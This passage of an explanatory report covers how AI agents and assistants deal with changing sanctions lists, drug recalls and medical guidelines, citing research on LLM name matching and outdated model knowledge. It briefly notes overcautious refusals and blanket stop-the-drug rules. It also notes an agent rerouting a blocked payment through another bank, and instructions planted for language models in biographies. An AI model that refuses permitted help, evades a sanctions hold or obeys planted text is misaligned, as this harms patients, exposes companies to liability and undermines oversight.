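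A federal judge blocked the sanctions on Albanese in May. About a week later the Treasury took her off the list, as Reuters' *US removes UN expert Francesca Albanese from sanctions list* (2026) reported on May 20. In June an appeals court partly suspended the judge's order and let the government enforce the sanctions again while the case continues, according to JURIST's *US appeals court maintains sanctions on UN Palestine rights expert* (2026).

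During the week in May, a bank with a perfect copy of the list would have found her name on it, although a court had already ruled against the sanctions. In June, after the appeals court had restored the sanctions, a bank that had saved the May list, or an assistant that had found the Reuters headline, could have treated her as free of them. No refresh interval solves both problems. A payment agent should not try to work out what a court order means for a particular bank, so a name in active litigation should go to a lawyer.

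### Matching names with language models

Banks cannot rely on exact spelling, because the same company may write its name in several ways. They use "fuzzy" matching, which scores how similar two pieces of text are. One common method, Levenshtein distance, counts how many letters you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. But a harmless variation and a different company's name can look equally similar to the name on the list. For example, "Havin Bank Ltd" is probably Havin Bank Limited, while "Haven Banking Co." is probably another bank.

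In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (2025), Allen and Hatfield of the US Federal Reserve tested whether language models can tell such cases apart. They took 260 organization names and 429 street addresses in ten countries from OFAC's lists as of March 2025. They paired each with an identical copy, a plausible variation, a confusingly similar name or address that belonged to someone else, and an unrelated one, for a total of 2,756 pairs. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the variations and the confusingly similar cases, and reviewed the results.

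Eight other models, a larger and a smaller one from each of Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon, then scored every pair from 0 to 100. Allen and Hatfield compared the models with four standard fuzzy matching methods and a stronger one that chooses among several methods based on the lengths of the two texts. They counted a pair as a match if its score passed a threshold, and averaged the results over thresholds from 80 to 95.

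Compared with the strongest fuzzy method, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives and detected 11% more of the true matches. The smaller models did nearly as well, with 80% fewer false positives and the same gain in detection. The threshold also mattered less for the models, because they scored most pairs near 0 or 100, while the fuzzy methods lost many true matches whenever the threshold rose.

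The gain in detection depends heavily on the comparison. On the raw text, it was 40% over the average of the four standard methods. It fell to about 17% after the researchers cleaned up the text, for example by replacing "ltd" with "limited", and to 11% against the strongest method. Much of the models' apparent skill at finding matches therefore came from recognizing abbreviations, which ordinary software can also handle. The reduction in false positives remained after all these adjustments and is the more convincing result.

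Allen and Hatfield's result may not fully apply to a bank's daily work. They left out the names of individuals because the lists contain many phonetic spellings of them. All ten countries they covered use the Roman alphabet, although they report that the most common original languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. Half of their pairs were true matches, but nearly all the customers a bank checks have nothing to do with sanctions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but someone would have to test them on people's names.

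The main drawback of language models is their speed. The larger ones took about three minutes for 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore built a cascade that accepts identical texts at once and calculates a fuzzy score for the rest. It treats pairs scoring below 45 as different and those above 98 as the same, and sends only the pairs in between to a language model. This cut the time by 45% without loss of accuracy, and using the fastest models halved it again.

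OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* describes how the organization, which compiles sanctions data from many governments, uses two LLMs to check whether a pair of entries refers to the same person. One acts as an analyst and the other as a senior reviewer who looks for reasons to reject the analyst's answer. If they disagree, a human decides. The models correctly separated two Austrian local politicians whose records had a similarity score of 0.97, because one served in the village of Schlins and the other in Schruns. They also made mistakes a clerk would be unlikely to make, such as doubting that a defense minister could later become prime minister.

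None of this helps if the list is out of date. A matching system compares a payee only with the entries in its copy, so it can't match a name that OFAC has added since the last refresh. MidFirst's systems had not checked its customers' names against the new entries, and nothing in the release suggests that the bank had trouble recognizing those names. A payment agent that still used Allen and Hatfield's copy from March 2025 would find no entries for the names that OFAC added in September 2026, whichever model it used.

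Better matching can even do harm when OFAC removes a name, because a system that recognizes more spellings will also recognize more spellings of the deleted name.

A slow matching method can itself cause delay. Suppose a bank wants to check its 100,000 customers against the 16 additions of September 17, 2026. Ignoring aliases, that is 1.6 million comparisons. At the speeds that Allen and Hatfield measured, fuzzy matching would take about half a minute, and a large language model making the comparisons one at a time would take more than eight days. The bank could run many copies of the model at once, but it is cheaper to reserve the model for doubtful cases, as the cascade does.

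### When governments' sanctions differ

Until March 2026 the SDN List included Belaruskali, a state-owned Belarusian company and one of the world's largest producers of potash, a fertilizer ingredient. OFAC removed it on March 26, along with its main exporter and a Ukrainian subsidiary, according to *OFAC Lifts Belarus Sovereign Debt Ban, Eases Sanctions on Belarusian Potash Sector* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The firm notes that the European Union and Britain did not follow, and that their sanctions on Belarus remained much stricter.

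American law had changed in two steps. In December 2025 OFAC licensed certain transactions with Belaruskali, but it kept the company on its sanctions list until March 2026. An assistant that checked only that list would have stopped some lawful payments during those three months, and afterward it might have let a European company break European law.

When one government forbids a payment and another merely permits it, a company bound by both countries' sanctions laws can obey both by not paying. The strictest applicable rule is the right one for that company because it isn't free to ignore either law. Customers facing conflicting travel warnings were free to travel, and following the strictest warning meant giving up trips they had good reason to take.

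The word "applicable" matters because an Italian shop has no general duty under American law to refuse to sell Albanese a coat for euros if no American person, product or bank is involved. The shop may still prefer to refuse, since the United States can sanction foreigners who give listed people material support. That is a business decision about risk, and somebody at the company should make it openly rather than let an assistant present it to her as a legal requirement.

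A true conflict arises when one law forbids a payment that another requires, or when one country punishes a company for obeying another country's sanctions. Choosing the stricter rule doesn't help, because obeying either law breaks the other. The company can ask one of the governments for an exemption, such as a specific license from OFAC. An AI agent should have no authority to choose which law to break, even if its instructions rank the two lists, because whoever wrote the ranking probably had in mind cases where one list was merely longer than the other.

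### A cross-border payment by an AI agent

Suppose an American farm-supply company has a branch in London and uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. On Monday, September 14, 2026, the branch approves a $90,000 payment to a fertilizer trader in Dubai. The payment is due on Thursday and is for a shipment that contains potash from Belaruskali.

The agent first has to establish whose rules apply. The company and its London branch must follow the American list. British sanctions apply too, because the branch does business in Britain. European Union rules would matter if, for example, a bank in the Union handled the payment. The trader in Dubai might otherwise be outside American jurisdiction, but payment in dollars brings the transaction within it.

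Belaruskali is no longer on the American list, so checking its name against that list won't flag it. Britain's stricter rules might still forbid the purchase. The agent should stop on Monday and ask the company's sanctions lawyer, because whether the purchase is legal depends on the exact product and contract as well as the seller's name.

Suppose the lawyer approves. The agent also checks the trader and its owners. The trader is on no list, but one owner, who holds 30%, is on the SDN List. Another owner, who holds 25%, is not. Because the listed share is below half, the 50 Percent Rule does not block the trader, though a careful company would already want a person to look at such a supplier.

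On Thursday OFAC updates its list and adds the second owner. The September 17 update was real, but this addition is invented. Listed owners now hold 55% of the trader, so it is blocked even though its own name still isn't on the list. If the agent relied on Monday's approval, it would send the money and the company would be liable. The same would happen if the agent checked again on Thursday but searched only for the trader's name.

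OFAC's advice to insurers, which it updated in 2024, suggests when to check. It recommends screening when an insurer issues, renews or changes a policy, when a customer makes a claim, before the insurer pays, and when OFAC updates its lists. For the payment agent, the corresponding moments are when the company takes on a supplier, when the supplier's bank details or owners change, when somebody approves an invoice, and immediately before the money leaves. Each new version of the list should also trigger a check of all existing suppliers and all payments that are waiting. The last check before payment matters most because the company may be unable to get the money back. (What the agent should do if it cannot reach the list at that moment is a separate problem.)

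When the agent discovers the change on Thursday, it should hold the payment and alert someone responsible for sanctions compliance, rather than the manager who wants the fertilizer. That person has to decide whether the company must freeze the money, whether a license applies and what to report to OFAC. Until then the agent should not cancel the payment, return any deposit or try another route. The rule against trying another route needs to be explicit, because an agent told to get suppliers paid may treat a failed dollar payment as a technical obstacle and try euros through a different bank, which could look like deliberate evasion.

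The agent should also ask when it cannot tell whether a payee is the listed person or a namesake. It can gather evidence first, such as a date of birth or registration number, but it should be wary of evidence the payee controls. OpenSanctions expects that someone will eventually plant instructions for language models in an official-looking biography. OFAC suggests that people whom a company has mistaken for a listed person send it a screenshot of OFAC's search results with their identity papers. The screenshot may help a human reviewer, but the agent should rerun the search itself because a screenshot may be old or forged.

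If the agent sends a reviewer 200 false alarms a day, the reviewer will soon start approving them without reading them. The language models in Allen and Hatfield's study could help most by clearing obvious namesakes, so that people have time for doubtful ownership and conflicting laws.

For every payment, the agent should record which version of each list it used, when it downloaded that version, what it compared and who approved any exception. OFAC requires companies to keep records of transactions covered by its rules for ten years. Because OFAC does not keep old versions of the list, the company's saved copy may be the only direct evidence of what list information was available to the agent when it paid.

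## Drug recalls limited to certain batches

A drug recall often covers only certain batches of one company's product, but people who ask an AI assistant about a medicine usually give only its name. An assistant that treats every batch as recalled may frighten people into stopping a medicine they need when nothing is wrong with their pills.

### How an American recall works

Most drug recalls in the United States are voluntary. The country's drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), can recommend or request a recall, but it cannot order one for most drugs. The FDA podcast transcript *Understanding Drug Recalls with Dr. Ileana Elder* mentions controlled substances as an exception.

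A recall begins when the company first notifies its direct customers, such as wholesalers, or the public of it. FDA then reviews the company's plan and assigns the recall to one of three classes. Class I covers drugs with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm. Class II covers drugs that may cause temporary harm but are unlikely to cause serious harm, and Class III covers faults such as minor labeling errors. Ghijs, Wynendaele and De Spiegeleer (2024), in *The continuing challenge of drug recalls*, found that Class I made up 14% of recalls between 2012 and 2023.

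Recalls also differ in depth, meaning how far down the supply chain they go. Class I recalls generally reach patients, Class II recalls stop at pharmacies and Class III recalls stop at wholesalers. Patients can generally keep taking a drug in a Class II or III recall unless the company or FDA tells them otherwise. FDA's *Drug recall information for consumers, health care professionals and industry* warns that stopping a recalled medicine may sometimes do more harm than continuing to take it.

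FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual*, in its July 2021 version, sets targets for how quickly staff should handle each step:

| Step | Target |
|---|---|
| Field office alerts FDA's recall staff | 1 working day after it has the necessary information |
| Field office recommends a class | 5 working days after the company supplies its information |
| FDA committee evaluates the health hazard | 2 working days, or 5 if the product is no longer in distribution |
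| FDA assigns the class | Normally 2 days |
| FDA closes the recall | 3 months after the company finishes its work |

These targets allow about nine working days for classification once the company has supplied its information. But FDA has said that classification can take weeks, or months if the evaluation is complex. Since June 2017 FDA has therefore included recalls that are "not yet classified" in its weekly Enforcement Report. The company's announcement may still come well before FDA's entry, according to FDA's *Enforcement Reports* page.

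An assistant with a perfect copy of the Enforcement Report can therefore still be late, because the report lags behind company announcements. It needs both sources, since many recalls never get a company announcement. It also shouldn't wait for the FDA to classify a recall before warning anyone, because a recall that ends up in Class I may be unclassified for its first weeks.

A recall's class, stated reason and batch codes can also change after FDA publishes the entry, and the Enforcement Report records these changes. If an assistant tells someone on Monday that her bottle is unaffected and the company adds a batch to the recall on Friday, the assistant's answer may have been wrong, and she won't know unless she asks again.

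FDA closes, or "terminates", a recall when it judges that the company has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the product under the recall plan. This does not make the recalled pills safe, and if the plan extended only as far as pharmacies, people may still have some of them at home. A bank can resume payments once OFAC takes a customer off its list, but an assistant should keep terminated recalls in its copy of the recall list, at least until the affected batches have expired.

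### Why the name of the drug is not enough

Even a hospital with full medical records cannot reliably tell which of its patients have recalled pills. *Automating Individualized Notification of Drug Recalls to Patients* (Gadgil, Pavlakos and colleagues, 2026) describes software built by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and the FDA that checked for new recalls every night, searched patients' medication lists for the recalled drugs and messaged each patient who matched. It worked in tests with invented patients and recalls, but UCSF never put it into use. The team expected false alarms to worry patients and add to the staff's workload.

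The false alarms came from a mismatch between two sets of codes. The FDA identifies a recalled product by its National Drug Code, which specifies the company, the product and the package size. The hospital's records show what the doctor prescribed, using a code that leaves out the manufacturer. So if one company recalled one strength of its lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, the software would match every patient prescribed lisinopril of that strength. Insurance claims data could have filled in the manufacturer for some patients, but only 70% of patients used a pharmacy that took part in the data service, and the service's records did not include batches.

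FDA tells consumers to compare the lot (batch) number on their medicine's label with the one in the recall notice, but most Americans will not find one on a prescription bottle. As of August 2025, only Colorado, Delaware, Oklahoma, Wyoming and Puerto Rico required pharmacies to print it there, and FDA has no authority to make the other states do so. Even a printed number might not show whether every pill in the bottle was recalled, because a pharmacy can fill one prescription with pills from different lots, as Gadgil and colleagues note in *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews* (2026).

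Patients can more easily find the manufacturer. UCSF showed a sample pill bottle to nine patients, and all nine could pick out the company's name. That is a very small sample from one medical center, but reading a name off a label is much easier than finding a batch number that probably isn't there.

A chatbot usually has less information than the hospital had, because it has only what the user types. Its false alarm rate would depend on how much of the drug the recall covers. In the largest recall of this kind, most matches on the drug's name would have been false alarms.

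### The valsartan recalls of 2018

In July 2018 companies around the world began to recall valsartan, a drug for high blood pressure and heart failure, because some of it contained NDMA, a chemical that probably causes cancer in humans. *Understanding the molecular–pharmaceutical basis of sartan recalls focusing on valsartan* traces the contamination to one Chinese manufacturer, Zhejiang Huahai, and apparently to a 2012 change in its production process. Routine batch checks missed the NDMA for years, and somebody found it by chance during other tests.

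Much of the valsartan on the market was not part of the recall. *Hypertension trials update* reports that the recall in Germany, which covered products from two Chinese manufacturers, affected about 40% of valsartan patients. An assistant that told every German valsartan user that their pills had been recalled would have been wrong about 60% of the time.

The danger from the contaminated pills was also small and built up slowly. The European Medicines Agency estimated, with deliberate caution, that 100,000 patients who took Zhejiang Huahai's valsartan at the highest dose every day for six years would have 22 extra cases of liver cancer over their lifetimes. If the risk is proportional to the number of pills taken, two more weeks of pills while waiting for a replacement would cause about one extra case in 700,000 patients.

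The FDA classified the nitrosamine recalls, including those of valsartan, as Class II. *Adherence, Switches, and Drug Spending After Angiotensin Receptor Blocker Recalls and Shortages* reports that during the shortages that followed, the FDA recommended that patients keep taking their prescriptions. An AI system with a simple safety rule that nobody should take a drug containing a carcinogen might well have told them to stop.

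On July 9, 2018, Health Canada, the national regulator, recalled six generic products containing valsartan, a blood pressure drug. Cynthia Jackevicius and colleagues studied the effect on patients in Ontario by linking the province's records of prescriptions, deaths and hospital care, according to Medical Xpress' *Impact of valsartan recall examined for Ontario, Canada* (2019). They followed 55,461 patients aged 65 or older, of whom 95% had high blood pressure and 5% had heart failure. Within a month, 73.8% had switched to a similar drug and 8.8% to a valsartan product outside the recall, as the American College of Cardiology's *Study Examines Effect of Valsartan Recall* (2019) reports.

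Global News reported that 10.7% of the patients, or about 5,900 people, did not replace their medication within three months. Some of them may have kept taking recalled pills they had left.

Emergency visits for high blood pressure rose by 55% in the month after the recall, according to The Hospitalist's *ED visits for hypertension in month after the 2018 recall spiked 55%* (2019). Only 0.17% of the patients, or about 94 people, went to an emergency department. If that is the figure for the month after the recall, the earlier figure was about 0.11%, and the increase was about 33 people.

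According to Healio (2020), Jackevicius and colleagues couldn't tell whether these people had come because of high readings or just to get a new prescription, so it isn't certain that their blood pressure was out of control. Visits and hospital stays for stroke did not jump after the recall, but both then began to rise, with an upward trend of 6% for visits and 8% for hospital stays. A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the recall caused those trends.

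The Ontario study is therefore modest evidence of harm, and it did not compare patients told to stop with patients told to continue. It does undermine the assumption that patients who lose a drug will promptly get another, because about one in ten of the older people it studied did not, even though their pharmacies still had several close substitutes. An assistant that tells a patient to stop taking a drug is relying on the patient getting a replacement, which may never happen.

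American results were more reassuring. In the study of drug use and spending, which covered 13.8 million people taking valsartan or one of two related drugs, average adherence to blood pressure treatment did not change in the 18 months after the recalls. Many patients switched within 90 days, but the increase in switching was smaller among people who paid cash or had one form of Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. An average over millions of patients can also hide a small group who stopped treatment. Advice to stop and find a substitute is riskiest for people who can't easily pay for another doctor's visit, and a chatbot generally lacks the information to identify them.

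### Different dates in Germany and Canada

National regulators acted on different days. Rudolph, Enners and colleagues (2020) report in *Impact of angiotensin receptor blocker product recalls on antihypertensive prescribing in Germany* that Germany announced its valsartan recalls on July 4, 2018. Health Canada's recall came five days later, so anyone in Toronto who searched for valsartan on July 6 could have found news of a recall in Germany but no Canadian notice.

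An assistant required to follow the strictest regulator would have applied the German recall in Canada. But a patient has no safe default comparable to a company's option not to pay. Taking a contaminated pill and leaving high blood pressure untreated are both risky, so it isn't obvious which regulator's position is stricter.

A foreign recall can still be a useful early warning. On July 6 the assistant could have told the user in Toronto that Germany was recalling some valsartan products, that Canada had not announced a recall, and that a pharmacist might be able to find out who had made the ingredient in her pills. It should not have compared her bottle with the German list and declared it safe, because a Canadian company could have bought the same ingredient and sold it under another name. It should also have told her to keep taking the drug in the meantime.

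### Answering a question about a recalled drug

Published tests of chatbots on recalled medicines are hard to find. The British consumer organization Which? tested ChatGPT's shopping advice and criticized it for choosing a dash cam with poor night-time footage, but that test covered product quality rather than recalls. A test on recalls would have to count both missed recalls and unnecessary advice to stop taking a drug as errors, because otherwise a chatbot could score well by telling every user to stop.

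Suppose a company recalls three batches of its valsartan tablets because of a contaminant. The recall is Class II and extends only to pharmacies. A woman in Ohio who takes valsartan for high blood pressure forgot this morning's tablet and asks an AI health assistant whether she can take it this evening. She doesn't know about the recall or which batch she has.

An assistant could refuse to discuss the dose of a recalled drug. This would keep it from helping anyone take a contaminated tablet, but a patient who is refused may well conclude that she should stop the drug altogether. If the assistant matched recalls by drug name alone, it would also refuse to answer ordinary questions about many common drugs, mostly from people whose pills were fine. Ghijs and colleagues found that companies started an average of 330 drug recalls a year and that the average recall lasted 1.3 years, which implies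 about 430 open recalls at any time. A single recall can cover several products. FDA's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 755 products in the 321 recalls that the agency classified that year.

Ohio doesn't require pharmacies to print the batch number on the label. If she were asked for it before getting an answer, she would probably search the bottle for a number that isn't there, or read out the prescription number by mistake. Her question about the missed tablet would go unanswered in the meantime.

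The assistant would serve her better by answering first and warning her afterward. It would give her the drug's instructions for a missed dose, which the contaminant does not change. Then it would explain that one company had recalled some batches of valsartan without asking patients to return their tablets, and that she should not stop taking hers on her own. It would also ask for the manufacturer's name on the label. In Ohio, the label may show a National Drug Code instead, which the assistant can use to look up the company.

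If another company made her tablets, the assistant can tell her that the recall does not affect her. If the company name matches, the assistant should send her to her pharmacy, which may be able to narrow down the batch and can replace the tablets or ask her doctor for a new prescription. The assistant should not promise that the pharmacy will know the batch, because pharmacies do not always have the number either.

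This warning is also a false alarm for most people who get it, and false alarms are part of the reason UCSF gave up on its messages. Unlike the hospital's software, though, the assistant can ask a question and withdraw the warning a few seconds later. It can also put the important facts in its answer, whereas UCSF's message put the details of the recall behind a link that only two of the nine patients would have opened without help.

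If a Class II recall extends only to pharmacies, a company might reasonably leave the warning out unless the user asks. FDA does not expect such recalls to reach patients, and Elder, the FDA official in the podcast, said letters from insurers about them cause confusion. The argument is weaker when the user is already talking to the assistant about that drug and may soon see a headline about it.

The assistant should ask for the manufacturer before it answers when the reason for the recall affects the dose. If the company had recalled the tablets because they were too strong, the usual advice about a missed dose could lead her to take too much. If the manufacturer's name matches or she can't find it, the assistant should tell her to call the pharmacy before taking the next tablet.

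Some recalls do require patients to stop using a drug immediately. When bacteria in certain eye drops caused infections, loss of vision and deaths, the FDA told people to stop using them at once. An assistant should pass on such an instruction before anything else, even to a user who asked only how many drops to use. Its copy of a recall must therefore include the drug's name, the reason for the recall, how far down the distribution chain it extends, and the instructions to patients.

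## Medical guidelines that models remember in old versions

A new clinical guideline can change the advice for everyone with a disease, whereas a drug recall affects one company's tablets. Guideline changes are also harder for a language model to handle, because its training data probably contains few batch numbers from recalls but may contain the old guideline many times, both in the original and in other texts that repeat it.

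### How guidelines change

Medical societies and health authorities write a guideline by gathering the research on a question, grading its strength and turning it into recommendations. They may take several years to revise it, so doctors also use reference works such as *BMJ Best Practice*, whose editors update the articles continuously. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput et al., 2026), a Google study in partnership with the publisher, compared the December 2025 and September 2026 versions of the 354 US articles in *BMJ Best Practice*. Editors had revised 283 of them, and 140 of those revisions changed the medical advice, so a copy nine months old would have contained outdated advice on about 40% of topics.

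Some guidelines change much faster than others. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a group of US cancer centers, issues four to six versions of its lung cancer guideline a year but only one to three of its liver cancer guideline, according to Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*. A single maximum age for all medical guidance would be too loose for lung cancer or needlessly strict for liver cancer.

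Few revisions simply reverse the old advice. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes between successive versions of guidelines in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. The new version added a recommendation in 541 of them and replaced one recommendation with another in only 73. Many of the rest changed a dose, a threshold, the group of patients covered or the strength of a recommendation.

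Old advice has also had more time to spread. Cochrane publishes reviews of medical research and updates their conclusions as new evidence arrives. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) counted how often the titles of Cochrane reviews appear in Dolma, a public collection of training text. The titles of the oldest reviews appeared most often, and the counts fell almost steadily for newer reviews.

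Vladika and colleagues then asked eight models 512 questions on which Cochrane had changed its conclusion. The models gave the outdated answer 32 to 41% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because guessing at random among the three possible answers ("supported", "refuted" and "not enough information") would produce the outdated one about a third of the time. OLMo 2, the model trained on Dolma, gave the fewest outdated answers. The test doesn't prove that frequent citation leads to outdated answers, though it remains a plausible reason.

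### A test that separates old advice from bad guesses

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a better test, TempoMed-Bench, in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They collected 23,195 candidate papers and assembled 3,411 guideline histories, each with at least one earlier version by the same organization on the same topic. Where they had the full text of both versions, a language model picked out recommendations that had changed, and a second check removed pairs of recommendations that concerned different patients or decisions. This left 721 changes, and a model wrote a multiple-choice question about each.

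In one multiple-choice question, a 45-year-old Korean woman has a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, high blood sugar and a fatty liver. The model must choose how to diagnose her under the 2024 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity. One option fits that guideline, which counts her waist measurement as evidence of excess fat. Another fits the 2022 version, which required a BMI of at least 25. Two distractors are plausible but match neither version, and the last option is "I do not know". If a model picks the 2022 answer far more often than the two distractors, it is probably drawing on the old guideline rather than guessing.

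Guan and colleagues tested 14 models, changing the order or labels of the options to reduce the effect of position. The table shows percentages for seven of the models. The rows don't add up to 100 because some answers were invalid.

| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Either distractor | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.69 | 15.05 | 2.87 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.11 | 16.85 | 3.06 | 0.00 |
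| GPT-4o | 44.95 | 7.59 | 1.67 | 36.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.05 | 18.49 | 6.33 | 14.66 |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.68 | 15.58 | 6.33 | 24.36 |
| MedGemma-4B | 60.10 | 24.97 | 14.75 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.92 | 25.29 | 14.01 | 5.59 |

The other seven were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-4B, MedGemma-1.5-4B and OLMo-3-7B. They chose the current advice 46 to 60% of the time.

When GPT-5 chose a wrong option, it picked the outdated guideline about five times as often as the two distractors combined. GPT-4o was much less accurate, but it gave outdated advice half as often because it answered "I do not know" in more than a third of cases. For a health assistant that can look things up, that answer is more useful than outdated advice.

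Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, even among those published before the models' knowledge cutoffs, and there was no sharp drop at the cutoffs. The cutoffs therefore don't fully explain the errors. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training data, which fits the counts from Dolma. A company can't assume that its model knows a guideline just because the guideline came out before the cutoff.

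When the question named the year of an older guideline, the models' accuracy was only 25.37 to 53.89% of their accuracy on current guidelines. Guan and colleagues suspect that training makes models forget old guidelines, but a model may also pick whichever option looks most modern. In a published example about safety checklists for radiotherapy, the option that matches the current guideline is the longest and most thorough of the four, so a model could choose it without knowing either version.

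Another test asked models whether they agreed with an old and a new recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at the right time in 3.64% of cases, and in 78.18% its answers followed no coherent pattern.

Search did not reliably improve accuracy. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to two systems that can search medical databases, ToolUniverse and Biomni. The largest drop was in GPT-5's accuracy on current advice, which fell from 79.7% to 76.55% with Biomni. The largest gain was in its accuracy on past advice, which rose from 37.73% to 51.87% with ToolUniverse but still left almost half the answers wrong. These scores are for the original questions, without the reordering.

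In one failed case, the model was asked about follow-up after treatment for a rare tumor of the digestive tract. It found the correct Spanish guideline from 2022, but a web search also returned other documents, including a 2023 guideline on the same tumor, and it answered incorrectly. Guan and colleagues attribute the error to the conflict between the documents.

### When the text and the model's memory disagree

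A model given a guideline may still repeat outdated advice it learned in training, or it may make the opposite error and accept a flawed document over correct advice it had learned.

Early experiments gave conflicting results about which error was more common. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 study, in which models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time, with a 2024 study, in which they followed the supplied text 96% of the time. The quality of the text seems to explain the difference. The 2021 researchers swapped one name for another in an existing passage, while the 2024 researchers used fluent passages that supported the false answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gives the same explanation. An outdated guideline is the same kind of text as the 2024 passages, since experts wrote it carefully and it was once correct.

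*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, reports that supplied text changes models' answers least on facts that vary over time or are in dispute. An assistant needs the text most for these facts.

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tested models on yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss, using 920 pairs of documents, one right and one wrong. GPT-4o answered 77.5% of the questions correctly from memory, 97.5% with the right document and 64.5% with the wrong one. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 80.2% from memory to 42.3% with the wrong document. The prompt had told the models to answer from the document, so many of these errors also came from following instructions.

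When GPT-4o received both documents, it scored 94.5% with the right one first and 81.1% with the right one second. A system that retrieves two versions of a guideline may therefore give different advice depending on which it lists first.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how much to trust the supplied text and how much to trust the model's memory. Where the text is usually newer and more authoritative, it gives the text a weight of at least 0.9 out of 1. That weight suits clinical guidelines only if a separate step has already checked the document's date and publisher. Otherwise, it would make the errors that Ahmed and colleagues found with outdated documents more likely.

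### Answers that are only partly updated

Zeng and colleagues tested newer models on changes from the guideline histories that Guan and colleagues had assembled. They gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, so the models didn't have to find or remember anything. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, recognized the change in 98.0% of its answers but included the whole change in only 77.9%. About 8% of its answers were medically wrong even though it had the new text.

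GPT-5 had helped build the test and also graded the answers, so two doctors checked 300 of them. The doctors were somewhat stricter than GPT-5 and judged 144 answers incomplete. Of those, 61 were medically wrong and the other 83 were acceptable despite the omission.

The errors varied with the kind of change. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, kept outdated content in 3.0% of its answers when the guideline had added a recommendation, but in 10.7% when it had changed the strength or certainty of an existing one. For example, an answer might still use "should" after the guideline has weakened it to "may".

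Telling Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers. The share of complete answers rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could be chance. Writing "always prefer the newest guideline" in the system prompt is worthwhile, but the assistant will still leave out parts of the new advice.

### Training new advice into a model

A developer can also try to change what the model remembers. Huang and colleagues, who work mainly at the Chinese company Xunfei Healthcare, took current NCCN recommendations and asked Qwen3-4B whether each was correct. When the model rejected one, they recorded the answer it gave instead and asked it to explain the difference. The training material contrasts current advice with the model's mistakes, whether or not they come from an earlier guideline.

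The researchers turned the contrasts into 2,530 short patient cases and trained copies of the model on them in four formats. The short-answer, multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank formats each cover one patient at a time. In the fourth, a matching exercise, several patients share one list of possible answers, so the model has to learn which advice fits which patient. In the main test, the models had to give the correct cancer stage for 1,992 cases from a US cancer registry.

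The original model got 57.6% right. Training with matching exercises raised this to 64.8%, and the other formats reached 61.5 to 62.7%. Without special training, the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 65.1%. The small model scored 59.6% when it was given three retrieved passages instead of training, though a larger model might make better use of them. The matching exercises also slightly improved the model's score on general medical conversations, from 0.247 to 0.263, while two methods that edit individual facts in the weights cut it below 0.1.

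Retraining is too slow to keep up with a guideline that changes every two or three months, and the best version of the small model still got more than a third of the stages wrong. Retraining could make a model less likely to use old advice when retrieval fails, but the model would still need a current copy of the guideline.

Huang and colleagues also found that a company checking such an update with an outdated exam could wrongly conclude that the update had failed. On the lung cancer part of an older exam called MedGUIDE, only 43.8% of the official answers still agreed with current NCCN advice. Training with matching exercises lowered the model's score there from 32.7% to 23.2%.

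The same exam suggests that strong models still often give outdated advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the lung cancer questions. Answers that are still valid can account for at most 43.8 points of that score, so it must have chosen an answer that NCCN no longer supports on at least 41% of the questions. For GPT-5.4, which scored 82.1%, the figure is at least 38%. The models may have chosen some of these answers because the questions' options come from the older guideline.

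### Editions for different countries

A guideline can be current and still be wrong for the patient's country. In the United States, guidelines recommend a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for all adults aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. Britain's health guidance body, NICE, tells doctors to first calculate the patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and routinely offer a statin if it is 10% or more. An otherwise healthy 46-year-old woman with diabetes and a risk of 4.5% would get a statin under the American advice but not the British.

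Bergamaschi and colleagues used this example in one of two tests of seven Gemini models. They wrote 731 pairs of cases for one test from differences between the US and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, and 630 cases for the other from its recent revisions. A Gemini model graded the treatment plans on a four-point scale, and only plans with the top grade counted as correct.

On the cases about revisions, the models followed the new advice 70.9% of the time on average without help. Web search raised this by 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the updated article raised it by 15.0. Every model did clearly worse with the outdated article than with no article.

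On the regional cases, the models scored 11.1 points higher with American patients than on the international versions of the same cases. Some used local terms, such as the British emergency number 999, but still applied American criteria, so a British patient might not notice that the advice was foreign. Web search raised international scores by 4.2 points. Giving the models the correct edition of the guidelines raised them by 18.9 points, to 77.0%, which was still below the 82.4% they scored on American cases with the correct edition.

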